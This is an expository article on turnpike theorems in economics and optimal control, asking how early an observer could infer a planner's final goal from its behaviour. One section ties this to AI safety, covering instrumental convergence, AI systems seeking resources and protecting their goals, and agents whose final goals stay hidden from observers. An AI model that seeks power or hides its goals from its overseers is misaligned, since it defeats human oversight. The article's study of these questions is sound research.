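# Can an observer infer an agent's final goal while it is still close to the turnpike?

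## Turnpike theorems and the question of visible goals

Turnpike theorems are results in mathematical economics and in optimal control, the branch of mathematics concerned with the best way to steer a system over time. They apply to plans that end far in the future. Under fairly broad conditions, the best such plan spends most of its time close to one particular state or growth path, called the turnpike, whose position depends on neither the planner's starting point nor the planner's final aim. Planners with quite different final aims may therefore act nearly alike for decades. An observer with good enough records might still use the small differences between them to infer a particular planner's aim long before the end. The theorems limit how large those differences can be, but they do not establish whether an observer could infer the aim from them.

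Suppose two planners each run an identical country for forty years. One wants as many ships as possible in the final year, the other as many houses. Neither ships nor houses help to make more of the same, so both planners spend most of the forty years building things that do, such as steel mills, power stations and machine shops. A visitor in the twentieth year sees two countries full of factories. The fortieth year is the horizon, when the plan ends and the final aim counts.

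### The growth path and the motorway

*A Model of General Economic Equilibrium*, by the mathematician John von Neumann (1945), showed how to define the best mix of factories. In his model people make goods out of other goods, often in a circle, as when steel is used to make machines and machines are used to make steel. Each process turns fixed amounts of some goods into fixed amounts of others, doubling every input doubles every output, and labour and natural resources never run short. People consume only the necessities of life, and all other income goes back into production. Von Neumann looked for states in which the economy "expands without change of structure", with every process growing by the same factor in each period. He proved that such a state exists and that its growth factor is the greatest the technology allows for the economy as a whole. He also proved that this factor equals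 the interest factor (one plus the interest rate) at which no process makes a profit.

For example, suppose a small invented economy produces in rounds of two years, so that forty years hold twenty rounds. Making a unit of steel takes 0.6 units of steel and 0.2 machines, and making a machine takes 0.4 of each. With 200 units of steel and 100 machines in stock, the planner can make exactly 250 units of steel and 125 machines, with nothing left idle. Both quantities have grown by 25 per cent, and the ratio of steel to machines is still two to one. Continued growth at this rate, with the ratio unchanged, is the economy's von Neumann path.

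Neither planner wants that ratio of steel to machines for its own sake. Suppose that on the last day the shipbuilder needs three units of steel for every machine, and the housebuilder needs one. The shipbuilder would still lose by setting aside ship parts from the beginning, because goods set aside after the first round don't grow, while goods left in production for the other nineteen rounds grow about 69-fold.

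In *Linear Programming and Economic Analysis* (1958), the economists Robert Dorfman, Paul Samuelson and Robert Solow compared the von Neumann path to a turnpike, an American toll motorway, with a network of minor roads beside it. On a long journey, the best route is to drive to the motorway, stay on it for most of the distance and leave it near the destination, even though this adds distance at both ends. If the two places are close together and the motorway is far away, the best route may not use it at all. They concluded that in the middle of a long plan, the best mix of capital is the one that grows fastest, which is "temporarily optimal" even if it is not the mix desired at the end. *Turnpike in optimal control and beyond* (Trélat and Zuazua, 2025) reprints the passage at length.

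In the invented economy one can calculate how long the two planners keep to the shared mix, by working backwards from what each needs on the last day. To end with three units of steel and one machine, the shipbuilder must hold 2.2 units of steel (0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 1) and one machine (0.2 × 3 + 0.4 × 1) a round earlier. Repeating the step gives the ratio that each planner holds at each earlier date:

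| Rounds before the end | Steel per machine, shipbuilder | Steel per machine, housebuilder |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.000 | 1.000 |
| 1 | 2.200 | 1.667 |
| 2 | 2.048 | 1.909 |
| 3 | 2.012 | 1.977 |
| 4 | 2.003 | 1.994 |
| 10 | 2.0000007 | 1.9999986 |

The gap between the two columns is an example of the goal-dependent deviation, the difference between the optimal paths of two agents who differ only in their goal. The deviation is easy to see in the last four years. At the halfway point it is only about one part in a million of a ratio for which an error of one per cent would be a good result in national statistics. It is still not zero, however, and this matters for whether an observer could infer the goal at that point.

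In 1961 Roy Radner explained why the detour is worthwhile in more complicated economies, where planners have many processes to choose from, and later proofs have often borrowed his argument. He valued all goods at the prices that go with the von Neumann path, and assumed that any mix of production noticeably different from the turnpike's loses at least a fixed share of value per round. He then compared the planner's route with a cautious alternative, which discards whatever does not fit the turnpike mix at the start and grows along the turnpike to the end. Suppose, for illustration, that the loss is at least 5 per cent per round and the cautious route secures at least half of the greatest conceivable final value. No sensible planner will then accept less than half. Thirteen rounds off the turnpike leave at most 0.95 to the thirteenth power, or 51 per cent, of that greatest value, and fourteen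 leave at most 49 per cent, so the planner spends at most thirteen rounds away from the turnpike. Other figures would give a different limit, but it would still not grow with the length of the plan.

### Goals at the end and goals along the way

Both planners so far care only about the last day. Most real planners also care about the years in between, because people need to consume throughout. The standard example is Frank Ramsey's 1928 theory of saving, in which a nation benefits from what it consumes each year and has to decide how much to save. Trélat and Zuazua list this theory alongside von Neumann's paper among the forerunners of the turnpike idea.

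Kolokoltsov and Yang (2012), in *The turnpike theorems for Markov games*, write the two kinds of goal into one formula. Let x(t) be the state at time t, here the stock of each kind of factory, and T the horizon. The planner chooses a path that makes the following sum as large as possible:

L(x(0), x(1)) + L(x(1), x(2)) + … + L(x(T−1), x(T)) + S(x(T))

L is the running payoff, the value or cost the agent counts at each step. S is the terminal payoff, the value the agent places on its state at the horizon. For the shipbuilder, S counts ships, and for the housebuilder, it counts houses. If both also want their populations fed to the same standard, they have the same L.

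The turnpike in this setting is the state x* that maximizes L(x, x), the running payoff to an agent who stays put. This definition does not involve the terminal payoff S, so two agents who differ only in their terminal payoffs share a turnpike, however different their final aims. A difference in running payoffs, however, can move the turnpike. A planner who minds smoke every year will usually settle on a different mix of factories from one who doesn't, and that difference lasts as long as the plan does. An observer has a much better chance of inferring goals that affect the running payoff, because the agent acts on them all the time.

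The classical theorem concerns a finite horizon T without discounting. For any small distance ε there is a time T₀, independent of T, such that whenever T is at least 2T₀, the optimal path stays within ε of the turnpike from time T₀ until time T − T₀. If we use the larger of the two planners' values of T₀, both planners are within ε of the same point throughout the middle of the plan, so they are within 2ε of each other. This is only an upper limit. In some models the deviation in the middle is exactly zero, and in some that break the theorem's conditions it is large from the first day.

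In the opening phase, the agent moves from its starting point towards the turnpike, and in the closing phase it leaves the turnpike for its final goal. Trélat and Zuazua describe a simple strategy that is nearly optimal over a long horizon, which is to steer quickly to the turnpike, stay there, and steer to the target shortly before the end. In the smooth problems they treat first, the gap between the optimal path and the turnpike shrinks exponentially with the distance from both ends of the horizon. An agent that starts very near the turnpike has almost no opening phase. Kolokoltsov and Yang call the corresponding result, in which the path is close to the turnpike from time zero, the early turnpike theorem.

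Economists also use the word "turnpike" for theorems about a different problem, in which the plan never ends and the agent discounts, meaning that it gives a payoff less weight the later it comes. A planner who discounts at 3 per cent a year gives a benefit forty years away about 30 per cent of the weight of the same benefit today. Kolokoltsov and Yang sort the results into asymptotic theorems, in which the path of a sufficiently patient agent converges to the turnpike, and neighbourhood theorems, in which the path eventually stays within some small distance of it. Because the plan never ends, it has no terminal payoff and no closing phase. The influence of the starting point fades along such a path. An observer can conclude from these theorems that a rich country and a poor one with the same tastes will come to look alike, but the theorems don't apply to the ships and houses, because their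 agents have no final goal to infer.

### Why AI researchers ask

A similar convergence worries people who study advanced AI. Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would tend to acquire resources and protect themselves and their goals unless someone took explicit steps to prevent it. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, called the general idea instrumental convergence. Some intermediate goals improve the chances of achieving a wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He thought this helps prediction, because one may foresee part of an agent's behaviour while knowing almost nothing about its final goals. It also makes the final goal harder to infer, because behaviour that suits nearly every goal is weak evidence for any one of them. Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing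 Convergent Instrumental Goals*, built a model similar to that of the two planners. Their agent values only the final state of a universe made up of separate regions, and it will generally take resources from regions it is indifferent to if it gains more resources than it uses in taking them. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, objects that a resource may be useful for most goals without most agents pursuing it, since agents have several goals at once. He would benefit from more money, for example, but he does not rob banks. The link between this debate and growth theory is an analogy, and theorems about factories do not by themselves apply to AI systems. In both, however, the difference that matters is between similar behaviour and identical behaviour. *Instrumental convergence*, an entry in Arbital's online encyclopedia of AI alignment, mentions that the best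 policies for making paperclips and for making diamonds would have much in common but are "not exactly the same".

### Where a goal might show

An agent near the turnpike could reveal its final goal through which resources it gathers, how fast it gathers them, or how it handles the opening phase.

The table above records the choice of resources. What an observer can infer from that choice depends largely on how finely they sort what the agent collects. According to Arbital, a broad strategy such as acquiring resources is far more likely to suit most goals than a narrow one such as mining them with pickaxes. By the same reasoning, an observer who only adds up the value of all factories cannot tell the shipbuilder from the housebuilder, while one who tracks steel per machine has at least some evidence. What an agent leaves alone may be just as informative. In the model of Benson-Tilsen and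 Soares, an agent that passes up resources it could profitably take from a region must generally care about the state of that region. Similarly, anyone who watched Thorstad walk past the bank would learn something about his values, though nothing about what he is saving for.

Speed is a less promising way to distinguish two planners who differ only in what they want on the last day. Technology alone fixes von Neumann's growth factor, so both countries grow by 25 per cent a round while they are on the turnpike. Slower growth would point to something else, perhaps consumption along the way or a modest aim that the planner has already met. But a modest aim need not slow an agent down. Bostrom describes an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. If it could acquire extra resources without giving anything up, it might keep doing so indefinitely to recheck the count. He also expects that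 agents without easy ways to gather or use resources will often find the investment not worthwhile. So the pace of accumulation can distinguish goals only where accumulating requires a sacrifice, and then it is better evidence of how much the agent wants than of what it wants.

The opening phase depends heavily on the horizon. Suppose both planners start in the invented economy with 200 units of steel and 100 machines, and have only two rounds. On the first day, the shipbuilder already needs slightly more steel per machine than the turnpike mix and leaves about two machines idle. The housebuilder needs less and leaves about nine units of steel idle. An observer could tell them apart before either had produced anything. With twenty rounds, the idle amounts fall below a billionth of a unit, so both planners start by using practically everything.

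## Theory for smooth choices: how small the deviation is and when it grows

In the invented economy of steel and machines, each extra round before the last day cuts the difference between the two planners to about a quarter of its size. Control theorists have proved a similar pattern for a wide class of problems in which an agent can vary its actions by any small amount. The goal-dependent deviation shrinks exponentially with the time left until the horizon, at a rate that depends on a few features of the agent and its surroundings.

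### The exponential turnpike theorem

Radner's argument limits how many rounds a planner spends off the turnpike, but not when those rounds occur. *Turnpike Properties in Optimal Control* (2020) notes that such theorems allow an optimal path to leave the turnpike in mid-plan and come back. An observer could easily mistake this detour for the pursuit of some goal. The exponential version limits the deviation at each date separately. The economists Truman Bewley (1982) and Lionel McKenzie (1986) found it first.

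The 2025 survey by Trélat and Zuazua begins with linear-quadratic problems, in which actions change the state in proportion to their size and costs rise with the square of any departure from a preferred value. (A cost is a negative payoff.) The agent starts at x₀, has to be at x₁ at the horizon T, and moves according to

x′(t) = A x(t) + B u(t)

where x′ is the rate at which the state changes. It chooses its actions to minimise the total, from time 0 to time T, of the running cost

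(x − x_d)ᵀ Q (x − x_d) + (u − u_d)ᵀ U (u − u_d)

The final aim is the end state x₁. The theorem is that for every horizon longer than some T₀, and at every time t along the way,

‖x(t) − x\*‖ + ‖u(t) − u\*‖ + ‖λ(t) − λ\*‖ ≤ C (‖x₀ − x\*‖ + ‖x₁ − x\*‖) (e^(−νt) + e^(−ν(T−t)))

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| x(t), u(t) | State and action at time t, each a list of one or more numbers |
| A, B | Matrices for how the state changes by itself and in response to actions |
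| x_d, u_d | The state and action the agent would prefer at every moment |
| Q, U | Weights on missing the preferred state and the preferred action (ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row) |
| x\*, u\* | The turnpike: the cheapest state and action at which the state stands still |
| λ(t), λ\* | The costate, a kind of price for how much a small increase in the state would reduce the remaining cost, and its value at the turnpike |
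| ‖ ‖ | The size of a list of numbers, so that ‖x − x\*‖ is a distance |
| C, ν | Positive constants; ν is the decay rate |

The constants T₀, C and ν depend on the four matrices but not on the starting point, the final aim or the length of the plan. If the decay rate is 1 per year and the plan lasts forty years, the last bracket is about 1 at either end and about four billionths at year twenty.

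### Why a final aim fades

The proof starts from Pontryagin's maximum principle, a standard set of conditions that every optimal path meets. Here they are equations for how the state and the costate change together, and the costate determines the action. The final goal does not appear in these equations and only fixes where the path has to end. Similarly, HET Website's *Optimal Growth* notes that for a nation that saves and must leave a minimum amount of capital per worker at the horizon, the dynamics are the same as in a plan without an end, apart from the terminal condition.

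If the state has n components, the state and costate together have 2n. Their deviation z from the turnpike obeys an equation of the form z′ = Mz, whose solutions are sums of patterns called modes. Trélat and Zuazua show that no mode stays constant in size, so by the symmetry of the equations, exactly n modes shrink exponentially and n grow exponentially. QuantEcon's *Lagrangian for LQ Control* explains that in problems with discrete time steps, the factors by which modes multiply at each step come in reciprocal pairs, such as ½ and 2. But knowing that each factor's reciprocal is also a factor doesn't guarantee equal numbers of growing and shrinking modes, since a matrix could have the factor 2 three times and ½ only once. The economist Boyd found this gap in several widely cited economic proofs.

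The deviation from the turnpike is therefore the sum of two parts, v(t) from the shrinking modes and w(t) from the growing ones. This sum is x₀ − x\* at time 0 and x₁ − x\* at the horizon. Over a long plan, v shrinks to almost zero by the horizon, so w must nearly equal x₁ − x\* there. Because w grows exponentially to that value, it is exponentially small earlier on. At time 0 it is close to zero, so v nearly equals x₀ − x\*.

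An observer needs a tighter bound than the theorem states, and the proof provides one. Applied to two agents in turn, the theorem allows them to differ near the start as well as near the end, because e^(−νt) is large at the start. But in a linear-quadratic problem, the difference between two optimal paths with the same starting point obeys the same equation, z′ = Mz, with a starting distance of zero. Its shrinking part only has to cancel its growing part at time 0, when the growing part is tiny. The gap between the agents is therefore at most a constant times e^(−ν(T−t)), with no e^(−νt) term.

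The gap is also never exactly zero in both the state and the costate at the same time. If two agents had the same state and costate at one moment, the equations would give them the same path from then on. Trélat and Zuazua use this reasoning to show that an agent that does not both start and end at the turnpike never reaches it exactly.

### A model with one state variable

A driver on a long straight road has to leave it at the end, one unit to the right or left of the middle. Let x be the driver's distance from the middle and u the sideways speed, so that x′ = u. The driver dislikes being away from the middle and moving sideways, so the running cost is x² + u². The turnpike is driving straight along the middle, with x = 0 and u = 0.

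Pontryagin's conditions reduce to x′ = λ and λ′ = x. Every solution has the form x(t) = a e^(−t) + b e^t, with one shrinking mode and one growing mode. For a driver who starts at x₀ and must end at g, the two end conditions give

x(t) = [x₀ sinh(T − t) + g sinh t] / sinh T

where sinh t stands for (e^t − e^(−t))/2. On a long journey a is close to x₀ and b is close to g e^(−T). With T = 20, the growing mode starts at about two billionths of g and reaches nearly the whole of g at the end.

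At time t, two drivers with the same starting point and the goals g = +1 and g = −1 are 2 sinh t / sinh T apart, wherever they started. After the first moments, this gap is approximately 2e^(−(T−t)).

| Time t (T = 20) | Time left | Gap between the drivers |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0.00009 |
| 15 | 5 | 0.0135 |
| 18 | 2 | 0.27 |
| 19 | 1 | 0.74 |
| 20 | 0 | 2 |

At time 0 the drivers are in the same place, but their sideways speeds already differ by 2/sinh 20, or about 8 billionths. Placing the exits ten times further apart would make every gap ten times larger, but a gap of any given size would appear only 2.3 time units earlier. How early an observer could notice the gap also depends on the size of the observation errors.

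Drivers gain almost nothing by getting such small differences right. If a driver already in the middle of the road stays there until five units before the end and then takes the best route to the exit, the total cost rises by less than a hundredth of one per cent. Waiting until two units before the end raises it by 3.7 per cent. A slightly careless agent could therefore have the same goal without producing the early part of the deviation, which requires almost perfect optimisation.

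The decay rate of 1 comes from the equal weights on distance and speed. If the running cost is x² + c u², the rate becomes 1/√c, so an agent that penalizes speed more heavily begins to prepare earlier. With c = 100 and the same journey of 20 units, the gap at the halfway point is 0.65. As c grows without limit, the path approaches a straight line from start to goal and the turnpike disappears, because the horizon is no longer long compared with √c, the time scale on which the agent changes course.

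### Aims with a price

Many agents would accept missing their target if reaching it took too much effort. We can model such an agent by replacing the required end state with a terminal penalty of k(x(T) − g)². Over a long journey, the driver ends at kg/(1 + k), which is halfway to the goal when k = 1 and nine-tenths of the way when k = 9. The deviation keeps its exponential shape but is smaller throughout.

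Huang and Song (2026), in *Horizon-Uniform Sensitivity and Decay of Terminal Reward Perturbations in Discrete-Time Pontryagin Systems*, prove a general result of this kind for problems with separate time steps, including nonlinear ones. They compare two agents that differ only in the terminal payoff. At time t their states, costates and actions differ by at most

C e^(−α(T−t)) × (the largest difference in slope between the two terminal payoffs)

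The first actions of the two agents differ by at most a constant times e^(−αT), where α can be any positive number below the rate of the slowest mode. The slopes matter because they give the value of having a little more or less of each thing at the end. Adding the same bonus to every outcome doesn't change the agents' choices.

Huang and Song checked the rate on a computed example with two state variables and one control. Its four modes form two reciprocal pairs, with multipliers of 0.367, 0.556, 1.798 and 2.723 per step. The mode that shrinks most slowly, 0.556, corresponds to a decay rate of 0.58664. They changed the terminal payoff slightly and recalculated the agent's first action for horizons of 20, 25, 30 and 35 steps. The effect on that action shrank as the horizon grew, at rates between 0.58706 and 0.58731. This close match supports their algebra, but it cannot show that real agents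 behave like the model.

The effects of some differences between goals fade twice as fast. In the same example, Huang and Song changed only the curvature of the terminal payoff (how sharply it falls away from its peak) and left the peak at the turnpike. The effect on the agent's rule for its first action faded at a rate of 1.17187, close to the predicted 1.17328.

The driver model shows why. Suppose one driver is indifferent to the final position, while another has the terminal cost x(T)². Both approach the middle of the road and end only about e^(−T) from it, so their preferences differ only over that small distance. The effect of this difference shrinks by another factor of e^(−T) on the way back to time 0. With T = 20 and a start one unit from the middle, the drivers' initial sideways speeds differ by about 8 parts in a billion billion. An observer therefore has a much smaller signal for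 inferring how strongly an agent wants to finish at the turnpike than for inferring which side of it the agent prefers.

Terminal payoffs that reward extremes have the opposite effect. If the driver's terminal payoff is s x(T)² + 2b x(T), where b is a preference for one side and s is a reward for being far out on either side, the driver ends at about b/(1 − s). Raising s from 0 to 0.9 therefore makes the whole deviation ten times larger, though it fades at the same rate. At s = 1 the solution breaks down. Huang and Song found a similar breakdown when they raised the curvature in their example far enough, so their nonlinear theorem covers only terminal payoffs of similar curvature and paths near the turnpike. The theorem also concerns paths that meet the first-order conditions, and showing that such a path is optimal requires a further check.

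An agent with no final goal can also leave the turnpike late in the plan. *The turnpike property in finite-dimensional nonlinear optimal control* (Trélat and Zuazua, 2014) gives an example in which the end state is free and carries no payoff. The agent prefers to be at position 2 with a speed of 7, but it cannot keep that speed and stay in place, so it spends most of the plan at position 1 with a speed of 0. It leaves this turnpike near the end because the consequences of moving that fall after the plan ends do not count. If the agent could have stayed at its preferred state, it would not have left the turnpike at the end.

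The modes in that example also oscillate. The difference between paths with two different final aims would fade at a rate of about 0.68 per unit of time and, in each coordinate, pass through zero about every 3.2 units. An observer who measured only the position at one of those moments would find no difference.

### What the opening phase reflects

During the opening phase, the agent behaves almost as if the plan had no end. For problems with fixed end points, Trélat and Zuazua (2014) describe the optimal path as approximately two endless paths joined together, one going from the starting point towards the turnpike and the other going from the final state towards the turnpike backwards in time. Because the final goal enters through the second path, it affects the first only through a correction of order e^(−νT).

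The total cost divides in the same way. Esteve, Kouhkouh and colleagues (2021) prove in *The Turnpike Property and the Long-Time Behavior of the Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman Equation* that, as the horizon T grows, the lowest possible cost from a state x₀ approaches the sum of three terms: the cost of getting from x₀ to the turnpike, the steady cost per unit of time multiplied by T, and the cost of leaving the turnpike for the final goal. Only the third term involves the final goal, and it does not depend on x₀. The best first action depends on how the remaining cost changes with the state, and a constant term does not affect that change.

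For the driver with a fixed exit, the exact cost is

[(x₀² + g²) cosh T − 2 x₀ g] / sinh T

where cosh T stands for (e^T + e^(−T))/2. For large T this is practically x₀² + g², and the steady cost is zero. The only term that combines the starting point with the goal is 2x₀g/sinh T. With x₀ = g = 1 and T = 20 it is about 8 billionths, and it is the entire reason why the goal affects the first move.

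In the same model, a difference in running payoffs reveals much more than a difference in final goals. Suppose two drivers start in the middle of the road, and one prefers to travel one unit to the right throughout the journey while the other prefers to travel one unit to the left. Their running costs are (x − 1)² + u² and (x + 1)² + u². Their initial sideways speeds are about +1 and −1, a gap of 2, compared with 8 billionths when only their final goals differ.

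The opening phase can still help an observer indirectly. In the undiscounted driver model, the agent approaches the turnpike at the same rate at which it later leaves. An observer who sees how quickly a driver moves to the middle can therefore estimate how long before the end the exit will begin to matter, but learns practically nothing about which exit it will be. If the agent starts on the turnpike, the observer cannot make this estimate because there is no approach to watch.

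### Impatient agents show their aim later

Now let the driver discount at rate r, which multiplies each cost at time t by e^(−rt). The equation for the path becomes x″ = r x′ + x, where x″ is the rate at which the speed changes. Its growing mode has the rate

(r + √(r² + 4)) / 2

which is 1 when r = 0 and rises with r. This is the rate at which the deviation fades as one looks back from the horizon. At r = 1 it is about 1.618, and the gaps between the two drivers become much smaller:

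| Time left | Gap without discounting | Gap at r = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.00009 | 0.0000002 |
| 5 | 0.0135 | 0.0006 |
| 2 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 0.74 | 0.40 |

An impatient driver puts off preparing for the exit and also approaches the turnpike more slowly, because both take effort now and bring their benefits later. The shrinking mode decays at the rate (√(r² + 4) − r)/2, which falls from 1 at r = 0 to about 0.618 at r = 1. After five units, a driver who doesn't discount has less than 1 per cent of the starting distance left, while the impatient driver has 4.5 per cent. Discounting therefore lengthens the opening phase, which holds almost no information about the final goal, and shortens the closing phase.

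An impatient agent with a soft goal also ends further from that goal. If the agent discounts the terminal cost k(x(T) − g)² along with its other costs, then with k = 1 it ends at 0.38g when the discount rate r is 1, compared with 0.5g without discounting.

Ordinary discount rates matter more when the agent adjusts slowly. If the time unit is a year and r is 3 per cent, the driver's decay rate rises only from 1 to 1.015, and the gap five years before the end falls from 0.0135 to 0.0125. For an agent with c = 100, which changes course gradually over about ten years, the same 3 per cent raises the decay rate from 0.1 to 0.116, and the gap ten years before the end of a very long plan falls from 0.74 to 0.63.

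Very heavy discounting can remove the turnpike. *Discounted LQR* (2025) examines linear-quadratic problems in which the optimal rule fails to bring the state to rest. This can happen in the driver model if the road slopes away from the middle on both sides, so that x′ = x + u and a car without correction drifts outwards. For r above 2, both modes grow, and a driver with no final aim lets the car drift. But two drivers with different exits stay close together until late. At r = 3, they are about 4 millionths apart five units before the end.

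An agent can therefore hide its final goal from an observer even when it is not near a turnpike, as long as the distant future has little influence on the present. *Abstract nonlinear sensitivity and turnpike analysis* (2020) first establishes that disturbances to the optimality conditions fade exponentially in time, then derives the turnpike property as one consequence. In nonlinear problems with discounting, the turnpike may exist only for an interval of discount factors and only for paths that begin near it, according to *Local turnpike analysis using local dissipativity for discrete time discounted optimal control* (2021).

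### Conditions and exceptions

The linear-quadratic theorem requires the system to be controllable, meaning that the agent can steer the state from any point to any other. The usual test is the Kalman condition, which holds when the columns of B, AB, …, Aⁿ⁻¹B together span all n dimensions of the state. The theorem also requires Q and U to be positive definite, so that they penalize every departure from the preferred state or action. It allows actions of any size.

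The second condition is there because, without a cost of distance, the driver model has only a running cost of u². The best path is then a straight line, and drivers with exits at +1 and −1 are already a full unit apart halfway. But a cost on every departure is not always necessary. Damm, Grüne and colleagues, in *An Exponential Turnpike Theorem for Dissipative Discrete Time Optimal Control Problems*, give an example in which the running cost is again u², but the state doubles at each step unless the agent acts. Holding any state other than zero then takes constant effort, and optimal paths approach zero in the middle of the plan, getting exponentially closer as the horizon lengthens.

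Their theorem replaces convexity, the requirement that costs curve upwards, with strict dissipativity. This condition first subtracts any cost that an agent merely shifts from one date to another by building up or running down something of value. Every step away from the turnpike must then cost more than a step on it, by an amount that increases with the distance. Radner's loss of value per round was an early version of this idea.

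A decay rate is of little use to an observer if it gets worse as the plan gets longer. *Diffusing-Horizon Model Predictive Control* (2020) warns that this happens in many applications, because the constraints linking one step to the next become harder to handle numerically as the number of steps grows. Na and Anitescu (2019), in *Exponential Decay in the Sensitivity Analysis of Nonlinear Dynamic Programming*, obtain a rate that does not depend on the horizon by assuming that controllability and the bounds on the problem's data hold uniformly over time. The result is also weaker for linear-quadratic problems that limit what the agent can do, where Esteve and colleagues prove that the path stays close to the turnpike in the middle, but not that it approaches it exponentially. Trélat and Zuazua mention systems, including models of rotating flexible beams, for which only polynomial rates have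 been proved. These rates are upper bounds on the deviation, so they allow for a goal that is easier to see in such systems but do not prove that it is.

For nonlinear problems the theorem is local, meaning it describes a path that is optimal among those staying near a particular steady state. A completely different path may have a lower cost. Trélat and Zuazua construct a problem in the plane with exactly one best steady state, close to the origin. The agent can also travel at zero cost around a circle of radius 3, far from that steady state. Over 100 time units, the best path near the steady state has a cost of 52.4, while one that goes out to the circle, travels round it and comes back has a cost of 45.7.

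When two turnpikes are equally good, the final goal can determine an agent's behaviour for most of the plan. Trélat and Zuazua study a system with one state variable and two equally good steady states, at about 0.06 and 1.96. The agent chooses the one with the smaller total loss from getting on and off. Their computed map shows that, for some starting points, this choice depends on the required end state. Two agents with the same start and different goals can then be about 1.9 apart throughout the middle of the plan, so an observer can tell them apart without precise measurements.

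Such a tie is rare, and producing one required setting a coefficient of the system to ten decimal places. If one turnpike has a slightly lower cost per unit of time, its advantage grows with the horizon and eventually outweighs any difference in the cost of getting on and off. For example, suppose turnpike A costs 0.01 less per unit of time than turnpike B, but the final goal makes getting on and off B cost 1 less in total. The goal then determines the choice for plans of up to about 100 units, and longer plans use A whatever the goal.

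The turnpike's position can depend on the starting or final state. In the problems of *Partial Exponential Turnpike Phenomenon in Linear-Convex Optimal Control* (2026), it depends on the starting state, so agents that start in the same state share a turnpike whatever their goals. It can also depend on the final state when part of the state affects neither the running cost nor how the state changes. Maslovskaya, Ober-Blöbaum and Wembe (2026) show this in *Non Static Exponential Turnpike Property for Optimal Control Problems with Symmetries* for problems such as moving a spacecraft to a set point on a new orbit.

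## Theory for other cases: no trace at all, or a trace from the start

The driver's final aim affects even the first move, though only by a few billionths, because a driver can steer by any amount, however small. Many agents must instead choose from a list of options, as when a chess player moves a piece or a bank decides whether to open a branch. For these agents, the final aim may make no difference for most of the plan. In some other models, the final aim makes a large difference from the first day, usually because the running payoff is the same for several routes through the middle of the plan.

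### Choices from a list

Suppose the road has seven lanes, and at each step the driver can stay in lane or cross any whole number of lanes. Each step carries a penalty equal to the square of the driver's distance from the middle lane plus the square of the number of lanes crossed. The journey is long, starts in the middle lane and must end in the rightmost lane, three lanes away. The table compares this driver with one who faces the same penalties but can take any position across the road.

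| Steps before the end | Distance from the middle, any position allowed | Distance from the middle, whole lanes only |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 | 1.146 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.438 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.167 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.0002 | 0 |

The lane driver stays exactly in the middle until two steps remain, then crosses one lane in the first step and two in the second. The total cost is 6, and leaving the middle earlier would raise it to at least 7. A driver bound for the leftmost lane behaves identically until the same moment, so better instruments would not help an observer tell the two apart before then.

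Shapiro (1968), in *Turnpike Planning Horizons for a Markovian Decision Model*, proved a general theorem of this kind. It covers agents with a finite number of states and actions, where each action brings a payoff and fixes the probabilities of the next state, and each step of delay multiplies a payoff's value by β, which is below 1. If the horizon is far enough away, the best first action is one that would also be best in a plan without an end. An endless plan has no terminal payoff, so if every state has only one such action, agents with different final goals all take it.

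*Turnpikes and Random Walk* (Piunovskiy, 2021) gives a short proof. Let V(s) be the best total payoff from state s in the endless plan, and V_k(s) the best total with k steps left, including the terminal payoff. An agent scores each action by its immediate payoff plus β times the expected value of the next state, using V for that value in the endless plan and V_k in the finite plan.

1. With no steps left, V_0 is simply the terminal payoff. Let D be the largest difference between V_0 and V in any state. Each extra step shrinks the difference by a factor of β or more, because the future enters the score only with weight β. With k steps left, V_k and V therefore differ by at most β^k D.
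2. Let Δ be the smallest amount by which any wrong action falls short of the best one in the endless plan. With finitely many states and actions, Δ is greater than zero.
3. Replacing V with V_k can lower the score of the best action by at most β^k D and raise the score of a wrong one by at most β^k D. If 2β^k D is less than Δ, the wrong action still loses.

With D = 100 and Δ = 1, this guarantees that the final aim has no influence until the last 104 steps if β is 0.95, or the last 528 if β is 0.99. Doubling D, which roughly means doubling the stakes at the horizon, adds 13 or 14 steps when β is 0.95. Smooth problems differ at the second step of the proof. A driver who can steer by any amount always has other actions arbitrarily close in value to the best one, so Δ is zero and there is no guarantee.

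The guarantee holds in every state at once, so an observer who pushes the agent off course to see how it reacts will also learn nothing about its final goal. The goal still affects V_k by up to β^k D, so someone who could inspect the agent's valuations as well as its actions might find it there.

These figures are probably too cautious. Only differences in value between states can change a choice, so a bonus of 100 for every possible ending would affect D but not behaviour. According to *Discounting, Ergodicity and Convergence for Markov Decision Processes*, how fast the best decisions settle depends on these relative values, which can settle faster than the discount factor alone would imply. One reason is that chance can make the agent's current position matter less for where it will finish. Suppose that at every step, whatever the agent does, there is a 10 per cent chance that an accident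 sends it back to a particular depot. Relative values then shrink by a factor of 0.9β per step instead of β, and the guarantee improves from 104 steps to 34, and from 528 to 46.

Mustafin, Sheng and Baumann (2025), in *Revisiting Value Iteration*, prove that relative values settle faster than β under a weaker assumption: the endless problem has a single best policy, and that policy leads to the same recurring group of states from every starting point. When they ran the calculation on a randomly generated problem with ten states, the error shrank at a steady rate clearly above 0.1% per step, even with a discount factor of 0.999.

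Agents that don't discount need a separate proof, because with β = 1 the differences no longer shrink by themselves. Piunovskiy's proof requires that an extra step eventually adds the same amount to the best total from every state. Without a condition like this, the result can fail. The depot guarantees the condition, and with the same figures the final goal has no influence until 51 steps before the end.

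### Ties and near-ties

Shapiro's theorem guarantees only that the first action will be among the best ones for an infinite horizon. If two actions tie, even a final goal with very little weight can decide between them. Piunovskiy notes that when actions tie, neither may stay optimal at the first step for all long horizons, so the best first action can keep changing as the horizon grows.

For example, a traveller has to board one of two boats and stay aboard. Each boat crosses a river once a day, and the two are always on opposite banks. Both are equally pleasant to live on. If the plan has an even number of days, a traveller who wants to finish on the north bank boards the boat that starts there, and one who wants to finish on the south bank boards the other. An observer can then infer the traveller's aim on the first day of a thousand-day plan. Heavy discounting doesn't change the choice,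 because the traveller has no other reason to prefer either boat. But the observer must know the exact number of days, because boarding the northern boat fits a northern aim if the number is even and a southern aim if it is odd.

An observer learns nothing from a tie if the agent can easily undo its choice. If the travellers could freely change boats at any time, they might as well pick one at random and switch at the end if necessary to reach the right bank.

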